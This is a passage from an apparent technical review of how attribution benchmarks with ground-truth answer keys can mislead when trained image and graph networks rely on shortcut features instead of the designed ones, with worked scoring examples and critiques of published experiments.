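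In the table, the network trained only on patterns fell from 99.3 to 79.2 per cent when symbols appeared in the same image. It had never learned the symbol code, but the symbols' pixels still changed its output, presumably because it treated them as part of the pattern. A network can therefore use a cue's pixels without having learned the cue. Attribution methods score pixels, so a correct attribution could highlight symbols that the network cannot tell apart.

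Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how far a network favours an easier feature over a more reliable one. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits, with an easy feature in the first half that a single linear layer could extract. The second half carried a harder feature based on exclusive or, which depends on how the digits combine, so the digits themselves have no linear relation to the label. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure reliance on each feature, they tested the network on data in which the other was uninformative.

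The network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature was right only 80 per cent of the time. A designer who assumed the network would use the better predictor would be wrong here. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and the accuracy at which the network starts to rely more on the easy feature may depend on how much data it has for learning the hard one.

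In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used images of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each property from the network's internal activations. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. After training, the weaker of two perfectly predictive features was sometimes harder to read than before. A network can encode a property that has no effect on its output, so this method shows what information a network retains but not whether the network uses it.

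### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines how easy a feature is by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one, because a single threshold separates the classes. In the paper's 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

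In one of their datasets, each of the 50 features determined the label perfectly. One feature was linear and the other 49 had five slabs. After training, they scrambled features, as Fisher and colleagues do, and measured how well the network's scores still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result stayed at 1.0 and the scores were essentially unchanged when they scrambled all 49 slab features, but the result fell to 0.5 when they scrambled the linear feature.

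Together, these two tests are strong evidence that the network did not use the slabs. If it had used them as a backup for the linear feature, it would have done better than chance when only the linear feature was random. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave the same result, as did a wide fully connected network trained with 249 complex features and one simple one. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the training data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

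In their image experiment, each input was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks trained on these images reached 100 per cent accuracy using the digit alone, and replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their outputs. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4 per cent, so the photographs also predicted the label.

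Networks even ignored the complex features when these were better predictors. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that allowed 100 per cent. Networks of six sizes reached 94.0 to 94.9 per cent on test data, and fell to chance when the linear feature was randomised. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not help. A benchmark maker could have noticed this problem from accuracy alone, because no network exceeded the 95 per cent that the linear feature allows by itself. When the linear feature had no noise, accuracy was perfect and so did not reveal the problem.

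Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer acquires this bias when trained on simplified data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many uninformative ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias more rigorously, again for networks with one hidden layer. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental.

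### Size, scale and variance

Features can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They built each input, a vector of 100 numbers, from two hidden values that each predicted the class, and made one value more available by multiplying its contribution by a larger factor.

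Relying partly on a weaker predictor can be right, since it may add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier and counted only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's as bias. When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied too much on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on that feature even when it was the worse predictor. The bias grew with network depth and was small in linear networks.

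They then used images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. Making a shape larger made its colour more available. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, favoured the larger shape when both predicted the label equally well. At a size ratio of four to one, it favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive.

Their theory gives a simple formula for this trade-off. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference between its sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 has the same sign as

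a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's scale and μ measures how far apart its averages are in the two classes. The feature with the larger product aμ therefore wins. A feature that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 1.28. The worse predictor wins once its scale is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the better one. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class and approximates the network's behaviour by a polynomial, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to the exact point at which a real network switches. In linear networks, the same analysis finds no bias towards the more available feature.

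The effect also appears in more realistic pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to classify birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with a conflicting background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour improved this accuracy.

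*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends this work. It found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so availability and correlation are hard to separate in practice. It also reports that when there are several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that early in training, a network learns the features that account for most of the variation in the raw data. They tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. The colour matched the class in 90 per cent of images. Colour accounted for 25.4 per cent of the variance between images, and the class of the digit for 16.6 per cent. As they predicted, the network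 learned colour, the shortcut, first, and the digit became dominant only later.

Whether a network relies on the digit or the colour depends on the training procedure. Li and colleagues trained one network on all images at once and another on random batches of 128, with some noise added to the images. Both fitted the training data perfectly and had similar test accuracies, 97.1 and 98.1 per cent. But when they examined how each image would change the network's weights, the images grouped by colour in the first network and by digit in the second. Two benchmark makers could therefore use the same data and reach almost the same accuracy with models that rely on different features.

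This evidence is limited because the grouping of the images is only an indirect sign that the network uses a feature, all the experiments use one dataset, and the theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle colour and digit. Colour was also wrong for a tenth of the images, so the network could reduce its training error by relying on the digit instead. Switching features would not reduce the error if both were equally reliable, as in the data of Scimeca and colleagues.

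### Texture bias, and why it is in dispute

The best-known claim about shortcuts in ordinary photographs is that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, while people recognise them by shape. It comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which object networks and people named. Networks trained on ImageNet more often named the texture, while people more often named the shape.

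*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes the test, which has 1,280 images made from 160 images that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. A network's shape bias is n_s/(n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of images for which it names the shape and n_t the number for which it names the texture. Images for which it names neither are not counted, so a network that named 100 shapes and 300 textures would have a shape bias of 0.25, even though it gave some other answer for the remaining 880 images. The paper also found that the two cues were not cleanly separated in some images.

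*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion. It argues that the images supplying texture also contained colour and pieces of outline, which the network may have responded to. It also argues that texture covered much of each picture, which strengthened its signal relative to shape. This second objection fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that larger objects have more influence.

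*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also objects that the test shows which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. For example, a network might add up evidence from both cues, with a weight of 0.6 for texture and 0.4 for shape. Texture would win every conflict, so the shape bias would be 0, even though shape supplies 40% of the network's score on a normal image.

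The objection is weaker against Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, because their test includes images that differ from a training image in only one cue. If the predicted class follows colour in almost every combination of cues, changing only the shape almost never changes the predicted class. Shape might still affect the class probabilities.

### Consequences for answer keys

Averaging attributions over many trained networks does not correct an answer key that lists several redundant features, unless chance decides which feature each network uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads expect training to favour perfectly interchangeable features equally often, so in that case the average could be spread over all the features in the key. But colour and orientation are not interchangeable, and neither are a digit and a photograph. Scimeca and colleagues trained from ten initialisations, and the same feature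 was favoured each time. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks into ensembles, which still ignored every complex feature.

These experiments are weaker evidence against benchmarks designed to have only one predictive cue. The researchers deliberately built competing features into most of their data, while careful benchmark makers try to remove them. For instance, the random colours, sizes and rotations in Domeniconi and colleagues' images remove several of the cues that networks relied on in other experiments. The control experiments support this approach, because networks learned the harder feature when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one and when Wolnitza and Dellen removed the pattern. Tables with correlated columns, such as Massi's, do contain competing features, but his models were decision trees and these experiments tested neural networks.

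When only one cue remains, a network could still use different parts of it, such as the sides or the corners of a square. The results on size and simplicity suggest that training would favour whichever part is easier to extract, but none of these experiments varied the parts of a single shape separately.

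## Benchmark models that were checked

A few researchers have tested networks trained on the kind of data used in attribution benchmarks. Some show a trained network only part of an input and record its prediction. Others search the data for unmarked features that predict the label, which shows what a network could have learned but not whether it did.

### A network trained on two images

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two classes with one image each. The image for class 0 had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The image for class 1 had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The answer key listed both objects in each image as relevant. The trained network classified both images correctly.

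Zhang and colleagues then made two copies of each image, one with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge-only images correctly but only one of the two centre-only images, the accuracy expected from guessing. They conclude that the network relied on the edge objects and completely ignored the centre ones, and they give this as a reason to set a network's weights by hand.

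Two test images of each kind are weak evidence for that conclusion. If the network were guessing at random on these unfamiliar images, it would still get both edge-only images right one time in four. Zhang and colleagues do not report the network's architecture or how many networks they trained, so a different random initialization might have given a different result.

Chance-level accuracy also does not prove that the centre object had no effect. One correct answer out of two means that the network put both centre-only images in the same class, which it can do while still responding to the centre. For example, a network might choose class 1 whenever its total score is above zero. The edge object contributes 3 in class 1 and −3 in class 0, the centre object contributes 1 or −1, an empty area contributes nothing, and the network always adds 2.

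| Image shown | Total for class 1 | Total for class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 6 | −2 | 100% |
| Edge object only | 5 | −1 | 100% |
| Centre object only | 3 | 1 | 50% |

This imaginary network has the same accuracies as the real one, but it does use the centre object, which supplies 2 of the 8 points that separate the two full images. Zhang and colleagues could have checked for such an effect by comparing the network's scores instead of its predicted classes. They could also have swapped the centre objects between the two images, which would have kept two objects in every picture, closer to the training data.

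The edge objects differed in position as well as shape, while both centre objects were in the same place. The network may therefore have learned only which corner was occupied, like the network that told stars from moons by their location. In that case the key is also wrong about the edge objects, because the network didn't use their shape and might have used the empty corners.

The experiment is more useful as a counterexample. A single highly accurate network that ignores one of two marked objects would be enough to show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network uses all the designed features. But the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in benchmarks with thousands of images and randomly placed objects, where position can't predict the label.

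### Dogs, birds and backgrounds

Zhou and colleagues checked data that Julius Adebayo and others had built in 2020 for a published evaluation of attribution methods. The data consisted of pictures of dogs and birds, with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. Adebayo's group wanted a model known to rely on the background so they could test whether attribution methods would reveal that fault.

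Zhou and colleagues report that Adebayo and his coauthors tested the model for this fault, found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should focus solely on the background. The test supports the claim that the background is enough for the model to classify an image, but not that a correct attribution should focus solely on it, because another feature could also be enough.

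Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the missing test and found that a model trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animal alone. Such a model uses both features, like the network that reports a defect when it detects at least one of two marks, so an attribution method that highlights the dog is not making a mistake.

It is not entirely clear which network Zhou and colleagues tested. The main text refers to a model trained on the earlier dataset, while an appendix refers to the network that Adebayo and others trained. If Zhou and colleagues trained a new network, their result shows that a model trained on this dataset can use the animal, but the original network might have ignored it.

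A picture of an animal without its background is unlike the training data, as were Zhang and colleagues' centre-only images. But high accuracy on altered images is easier to interpret than low accuracy. A network is unlikely to classify many strange images correctly by accident, so high accuracy shows that it can use the remaining information. Low accuracy could mean that the network did not learn to use the remaining feature during training, or only that it responds erratically to strange images.

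### The silhouette leak

Even high accuracy can mislead when the altered image still contains traces of the part that was removed. Zhou and colleagues point out that cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole. A network could recognise the outline and answer "dog" without using anything else in the background, so accuracy on such an image doesn't prove that the network relies on the scenery.

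The leak affects the answer key as well as the test. Zhou and colleagues mention an attribution map from the 2020 work that cuts out the dog's shape perfectly. This looks like a correct attribution to the background, but it could also mean that the network uses the dog's contour, which would contradict the claim that the foreground doesn't matter. The contour belongs to both regions, so a mask that assigns every pixel to either the dog or the background can't distinguish between the two explanations.

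Filling a hole of the same size and shape in every picture would remove the outline as a clue. One could also test the network on scenes that never contained an animal. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem in their own data by marking every region that an inserted feature could alter.

Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of a 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim. In one of its tasks, a network classifies the background while an object in the foreground also correlates with the label. Yang and Kim argued that the object should therefore receive high attribution. Zhou and colleagues reply that the background already predicts the label perfectly, so a network could ignore the object.

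Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Yang and Kim offered evidence from trained networks that features can go unused. But that evidence was poor performance on images outside the training distribution, and the networks might have behaved erratically on such images rather than ignored the feature. Yang and Kim also used a cropping procedure that leaves silhouettes. In their defence, the title of their paper mentions only "relative feature importance". This is a weaker requirement than an exact mask, since one feature only has to matter more than another, but a network that ignores the foreground object would still not meet it.

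### Motifs planted in graphs

Benchmarks with answer keys often use graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's internal values by combining them with those of its neighbours, then uses the results to classify a node or the whole graph. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* that evaluation for images and text is largely qualitative because ground-truth attributions are expensive to obtain. In an artificial graph, a program can plant a small subgraph, called a motif, and record exactly where it is.

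Attribution methods for graphs typically score nodes, though some score edges or features (Tortorella, 2025). The benchmark procedure is otherwise the same as for images.

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) is the best-known criticism of this procedure. Agarwal and colleagues, who built the graph benchmark library GraphXAI partly in response, name three of the paper's objections. First, if a graph contains two motifs that each determine the label, the network may use either. Second, a network trained too weakly to predict well may follow an entirely different rule. Third, some answer keys are so easy to match that randomly chosen nodes or edges score well. This last problem makes a benchmark uninformative even if the network uses every edge in the key.

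*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes an experiment on negative evidence, meaning features that count against a class. Planted motifs don't work well as ground truth for networks that use such evidence. If only one class contains a motif, a network can recognise the other class by the motif's absence, and no subgraph in that other class could serve as the correct attribution.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also reports pitfalls in how researchers generate artificial graphs, score explanations and present them. It studies the consequences empirically and proposes remedies.

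Even a single motif can be partly redundant. A common motif is the house, a square with a triangle on top, which has five nodes and six edges. If the rest of the graph contains no triangles, a network can recognise a house by its triangle alone. A correct attribution would then highlight the triangle's three edges and miss half of an answer key that marks all six. Similarly, a network can recognise a square in an image by its corners.

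### Counting edges instead of finding houses

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) asked in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* what trained networks had learned. They used four artificial datasets, each with two classes of random graphs that differ in which motifs, if any, they contain.

In BA2Motif, one class contains a house and the other a ring of five nodes. In BA2grid, one class contains a three-by-three grid and the other no motif. In GridHouse, graphs in one class contain both a grid and a house, while graphs in the other contain only one of them. In HouseColors, one class has at least one green house and the other at least one blue house.

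Three kinds of graph network were trained on each dataset. GIN and GC are convolutional networks, which learn separate weights for each round of updates. GESN is recursive and applies the same update repeatedly, using internal weights that are never trained. The best network of each kind classified every graph in the training, validation and test sets correctly, so accuracy did not reveal any problem.

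But three of the four datasets have a much simpler solution. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the average degree over all nodes separates the classes perfectly:

| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA2Motif | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In BA2Motif, this shortcut comes from a difference of one edge between the two motifs. A house and a ring both have five nodes, but the house has six edges and the ring has five. Each edge adds to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. The averages of 2.00 and 2.08 correspond to graphs of 25 nodes with 25 and 26 edges. A network can therefore solve the task by detecting the extra edge, without recognising a house.

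Average degree is also easy for a graph network to compute. Every node in these three datasets starts with the same value, so when a network such as GIN adds up the values of a node's neighbours, the sum is proportional to the node's degree. The network can therefore compute degree in one round of updates, whereas recognising a house requires information about how several nodes connect.

Fontanesi and colleagues wrote a second answer key to find out which rule the networks had learned. It marks the nodes with a degree above 3, since these raise the average. They compared attributions with both keys. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen node inside the key receives a higher attribution than one outside it. A score of 1 is perfect, and random attributions score about 0.5. The table shows the results for integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM).

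| Dataset | Network | CAM, motif key | CAM, degree key | Integrated gradients, motif key | Integrated gradients, degree key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.808 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GC | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.776 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
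| GridHouse | GESN | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.823 | 1.0 |

For GESN, both methods match the degree key almost perfectly and the motif key much less well on all three datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN had learned to use average degree, while the convolutional networks relied more on the motifs.

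Their figures for the convolutional networks are less clear. Both methods match the motif key better than the degree key in only one of six cases, GIN on BA2Motif. For GC on the same data, both match the degree key better. In the other four, CAM matches the motif key better and integrated gradients matches the degree key better. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients tends to highlight nodes with many neighbours when the node values carry no information. If so, its scores reflect the method as well as the network. The two keys also overlap, because the middle node of a grid has four neighbours and so appears in both.

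A deeper problem with this design is that Fontanesi and colleagues use attributions to infer what the networks learned, when attribution benchmarks exist because nobody knows which attribution methods to trust. They also discarded a third method, GNNExplainer, because its scores against the original keys were mostly close to those of random attributions. They did this before questioning the keys, and did not score GNNExplainer against the degree key.

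A direct test would avoid this circularity. One could take a graph with a ring and add an edge between two nodes outside the ring, which raises the average degree to 2.08 without adding a house. A network that uses average degree should then change its answer, while one that detects houses should not. The shortcut certainly exists, but without such a test, GESN's reliance on it is only likely, and what the convolutional networks use is uncertain.

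### How GraphXAI tries to avoid these faults

Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen, the data generator in GraphXAI, to give each prediction a single answer key. It builds many small subgraphs around copies of a motif and connects them into one large graph. A node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood. The standard dataset has about 1,200 house motifs and more than 10,000 nodes. Every node has one or two houses nearby, and that number is its class.

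Counting motifs removes one kind of redundancy. If the label recorded only whether a house was present, a node near two houses would have two sufficient explanations. When the label is the number of houses, a network has to use both to tell two from one. However, it still doesn't need every node the key marks, because the key marks all of a house's nodes and a house counts as soon as one of them is a neighbour.

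The key can also include houses that don't affect the label. Agarwal and colleagues define a node's label by the motifs that touch its immediate neighbours, but they define its mask by the motifs within the network's range, which is three steps for the three-layer networks in their experiments. So a house three steps away would be in the mask even if it had no influence on the label.

The generator also gives nodes numerical features. In the standard dataset, 4 of the 11 features carry information about the label and the rest are random. The informative features can help a network classify nodes without using the graph's structure, and Agarwal and colleagues note that stronger features make the task easier for a classifier that uses only features. They provide separate masks for nodes, edges and features, but a network may rely more on one source of information than another. The experiments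 on competing cues suggest that it would rely more on the easier one.

One of their results could be a sign of this. They measured how well a network's predictions survived when they kept only the node features that an attribution method ranked highest. Even the best method beat a random choice of features by only 0.001. Either the methods failed to find the informative features, or the network's predictions did not depend much on them. A benchmark that scores attributions only against the data's answer key can't distinguish these explanations.

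GraphXAI improves on benchmarks that planted a motif and assumed it was the only explanation. It varies the size of the motif and the strength of the features, and when several answer keys are valid, it accepts whichever fits best. These measures make the rule behind the data clearer, but they don't guarantee that a network learns that rule.

### Checking for use before scoring

Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, tie the answer key to a change in the network's predictions. They take nodes that a trained network has misclassified, add edges (called decoys) that connect each one to training nodes that share its correct label, and retrain the network. They score attributions only for nodes that the retrained network classifies correctly, using the decoys as the answer key.

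Rathee and colleagues take a prediction that changes from wrong to right as evidence that the network used the new edges. Their approach excludes nodes on which the decoys had no apparent effect, which the usual procedure would also score. They contrast it with planted motifs, where it is not always clear that the network picked up the motif.

The check is still imperfect because it compares two different networks. Retraining alone can change some predictions, as the experiments with different random seeds showed, so a node might become correct for reasons unrelated to its decoys. A network might also use only two of five decoys. Removing the decoys from the retrained network one at a time, and then in groups, would show which ones its prediction depends on.

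### Evidence that networks use the designed features

Some results suggest that trained networks do use what the designer intended. The clearest case in Fontanesi and colleagues' experiments is HouseColors, where average degree doesn't help distinguish the classes because it has the same range in both. Scored against the original key, integrated gradients and CAM reached between 0.947 and 0.996 for all three networks, including GESN, which had apparently relied on average degree in the other datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues take this as an indication that all three learned the intended rule.

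The pattern fits the control experiments described earlier, in which networks learned a harder feature once the easy one was no longer available. But the evidence again comes from attributions, and high scores show only that the right nodes ranked above the others. A network that counted green and blue nodes and ignored their arrangement could produce the same ranking if those colours were concentrated in the houses.

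*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) offers indirect support by comparing two kinds of score. One kind measures agreement with an answer key. The other measures necessity (whether the network's prediction changes when the highlighted part is removed) and sufficiency (whether the prediction stays the same when only that part remains). The two kinds of score ranked attribution methods in much the same order on three datasets with answer keys, including the house-motif dataset BA-Shapes.

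The correlation is some evidence that the networks used at least part of what the keys marked. If they had ignored the motifs completely, a method that highlighted a motif would score well against the key, but removing the motif would not change the prediction, so we would not expect the two tests to agree.

Agreement between the rankings can't show that the keys were complete or exact. For example, if a network used only the triangle in each house, a method that highlighted the triangle would do better on both kinds of score than one that highlighted random edges. The rankings would agree even though the network ignored half of the key. Necessity and sufficiency scores also come from graphs with parts missing, which may be unfamiliar to the network, so they are open to the same doubts as the tests on images.

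*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) criticises graph benchmarks for relying on artificial datasets and on measures not directly linked to faithfulness. It instead uses real molecules with known rationales for their labels. A chemical rule can explain why a molecule has a certain label, but a network trained on real molecules can still learn to use another feature that occurs alongside the one in the rule.

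## How the mismatch changes scores and rankings

When a network follows a different rule from the one in the answer key, the effect on a benchmark depends on how the benchmark scores attributions. Suppose an image of 100 by 100 pixels contains a centre object of 300 pixels and an edge object of 100. The designer made both relevant, so the mask covers all 400 pixels. But the trained model classifies every image correctly using only the edge object, as Zhang and colleagues concluded about their own network.

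Suppose two attribution methods explain this model. Method A marks exactly the 100 pixels the model uses. Method B marks every visible object, whether or not the model uses it.

All of A's pixels lie inside the mask, so its precision is 1, but they cover only a quarter of the mask, so its recall is 0.25 and its F1 score is 0.4. B matches the mask exactly, so its F1 score is 1. When the methods are scored against the pixels that the model uses, A has an F1 score of 1, while B has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. A benchmark that used the mask would therefore rank B above A, even though B ignores the model.

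Other measures that reward covering the whole mask have the same problem. The Jaccard index is 0.25 for A and 1 for B. Rank accuracy is calculated from the 400 highest-scoring pixels, but A gives a score to only 100. If the software picks the other 300 pixels at random, about nine of them fall on the centre object, and A's rank accuracy is about 0.27.

### Measures that ignore omissions

Mass accuracy doesn't penalise a method for leaving out part of the mask. A and B both score 1, so partial use no longer lowers A's score.

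*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes this measure for that reason. Its models distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. The paper concedes that a model may use only some of the marked pixels, and holds that an explanation showing that subset is equally correct.

However, mass accuracy does not penalise B for putting three quarters of its attribution on an object the model ignores. If 5 per cent of A's attribution falls on the background, A scores 0.95 and ranks below B, which still scores 1.

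*XAI-TRIS* also uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far attribution would have to move to match the mask. If the two objects are 45 pixels apart, three quarters of A's attribution has to move that far, so the average distance is about 34 pixels. Dividing this by the image's diagonal of 140 pixels and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.76. A is penalized less than on F1 but still ranks below B.

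### A shortcut outside the mask

Now suppose the model ignores both objects and uses a watermark of 100 pixels elsewhere in the image. A marks the watermark and scores zero for precision, recall and mass accuracy. B marks both objects and the watermark, so 400 of its 500 pixels lie inside the mask.

| Model uses | Measure | A against mask | B against mask | A against used pixels | B against used pixels |
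|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge object | F1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Edge object | Mass accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Watermark | F1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Watermark | Mass accuracy | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Even a map of 400 random pixels would score higher than A here, because about 16 of them would lie inside the mask, for a precision of 0.04. Mass accuracy therefore does not penalize a faithful method when the model uses only part of what the mask marks, but it does when the model uses something outside the mask.

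If a model uses a square's corners and the pixels just outside them, a faithful method loses on both recall and mass accuracy.

### When a ranking survives

A simple equation shows when mass accuracy still ranks two methods correctly. Let S be a method's mass accuracy against the mask and T its mass accuracy against the pixels that the model uses. Let p be the share of its attribution on marked pixels that the model ignores, and q the share on unmarked pixels that the model uses. Then

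T = S − p + q.

If two methods have the same p − q, S and T rank them in the same order. Otherwise, the method with the higher S also has the higher T only if its lead on S is larger than the amount by which its p − q exceeds the other's. In the first example, A and B tie on S, but p is 0 for A and 0.75 for B, so T is 1 for A and 0.25 for B.

Rankings by F1 can also stay correct when the scores are wrong. Suppose a weaker version of A marks 50 of the used pixels and 50 background pixels. Against the mask, its F1 score is 0.2 and A's is 0.4. Against the used pixels, the scores are 0.5 and 1. Both methods score too low against the mask, but their order is correct because neither marks the unused object. The ranking fails when one method marks only what the model uses and the other marks the objects in the picture whether or not the model uses them.

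A benchmark can fail to reveal B's fault even when its model uses the whole mask. If the model uses all 400 pixels and nothing else is visible, A and B mark the same pixels and both score 1. Their scores would differ only if the image also had visible objects outside the mask. The scenes Arras and colleagues used contain such objects, so on their simple questions B would lose precision by marking objects the question is not about.

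### Do real methods mark whatever stands out?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions depend more on what a model has learned or on what stands out in the image. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the confounded condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced condition, it appeared on half the photographs of each animal. In the third condition, no training image had a watermark.

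Classification performance was measured as the probability that a network scores a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. Networks trained on confounded data scored 0.92 on images of the same kind. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, so they had learned to use the watermark. Networks trained on balanced data stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

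Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods on every test image, with and without the watermark. Besides integrated gradients, they used Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP using gradients, and deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back onto the image. The other two were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. They also ran an edge-detection filter, which does not use the network.

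They divided the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average per pixel over the whole image, so a value of 2 means the watermark's pixels received twice the average. The table gives the mean values for cat images with the watermark in a fixed position.

| Method | Trained on confounded data | Trained on balanced data | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
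| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

When the same images had no watermark, the five methods gave that area between 0.99 and 1.24 times the average. Across all three conditions, the watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the measure, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend more on salience, or how strongly something stands out in the test image, than on what the model has learned.

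All five methods gave the watermark slightly more attribution in the confounded condition than in the balanced one, and the difference was statistically clear. A method that ignores the model would give the same result in all three columns, as the edge filter does. These results therefore don't show that the five methods behave exactly like B.

The high values for networks trained without watermarks may also be partly correct. These networks scored 0.90 on clean photographs, but 0.85 on the same photographs when most of the dogs and a few of the cats had watermarks. The watermark changed their outputs, so they used it even though it wasn't in their training data. Clark and colleagues compared attributions with and without the watermark, but not how much the watermark changed each output, so we can't tell how much attribution it should have received.

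A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the methods respond to the image itself. It reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that 0 stood for white instead of black, and trained new networks, which classified about as well as before. Adding the watermark now lowered the area's share of attribution in all three conditions with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and in two with integrated gradients.

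Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from a reference value, here 0. This helps explain the reversal, because a bright watermark is far from 0 in the first coding and close to 0 in the second. An arbitrary choice of coding can therefore outweigh the model's gradients. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ did not show this reversal.

They found a similar pattern with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, in which they altered the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to the changes only when brightness had predicted the label in training.

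The methods tested therefore share some of B's fault, at least for this type of network and the software's default settings. A benchmark whose marked objects stand out could give them high scores for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues warn that visually prominent features, "such as artificial lesions inserted into medical images", may inflate benchmark scores, and they call for informative features that blend into the surrounding image.

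The warning applies to an earlier paper that four of them co-wrote, *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark adds three to five white lesions to each brain scan, and the network has to decide whether they are round or irregular. A method that highlighted bright spots could score well without reflecting how the network judges the lesions' shape.

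### The case for scoring against the data

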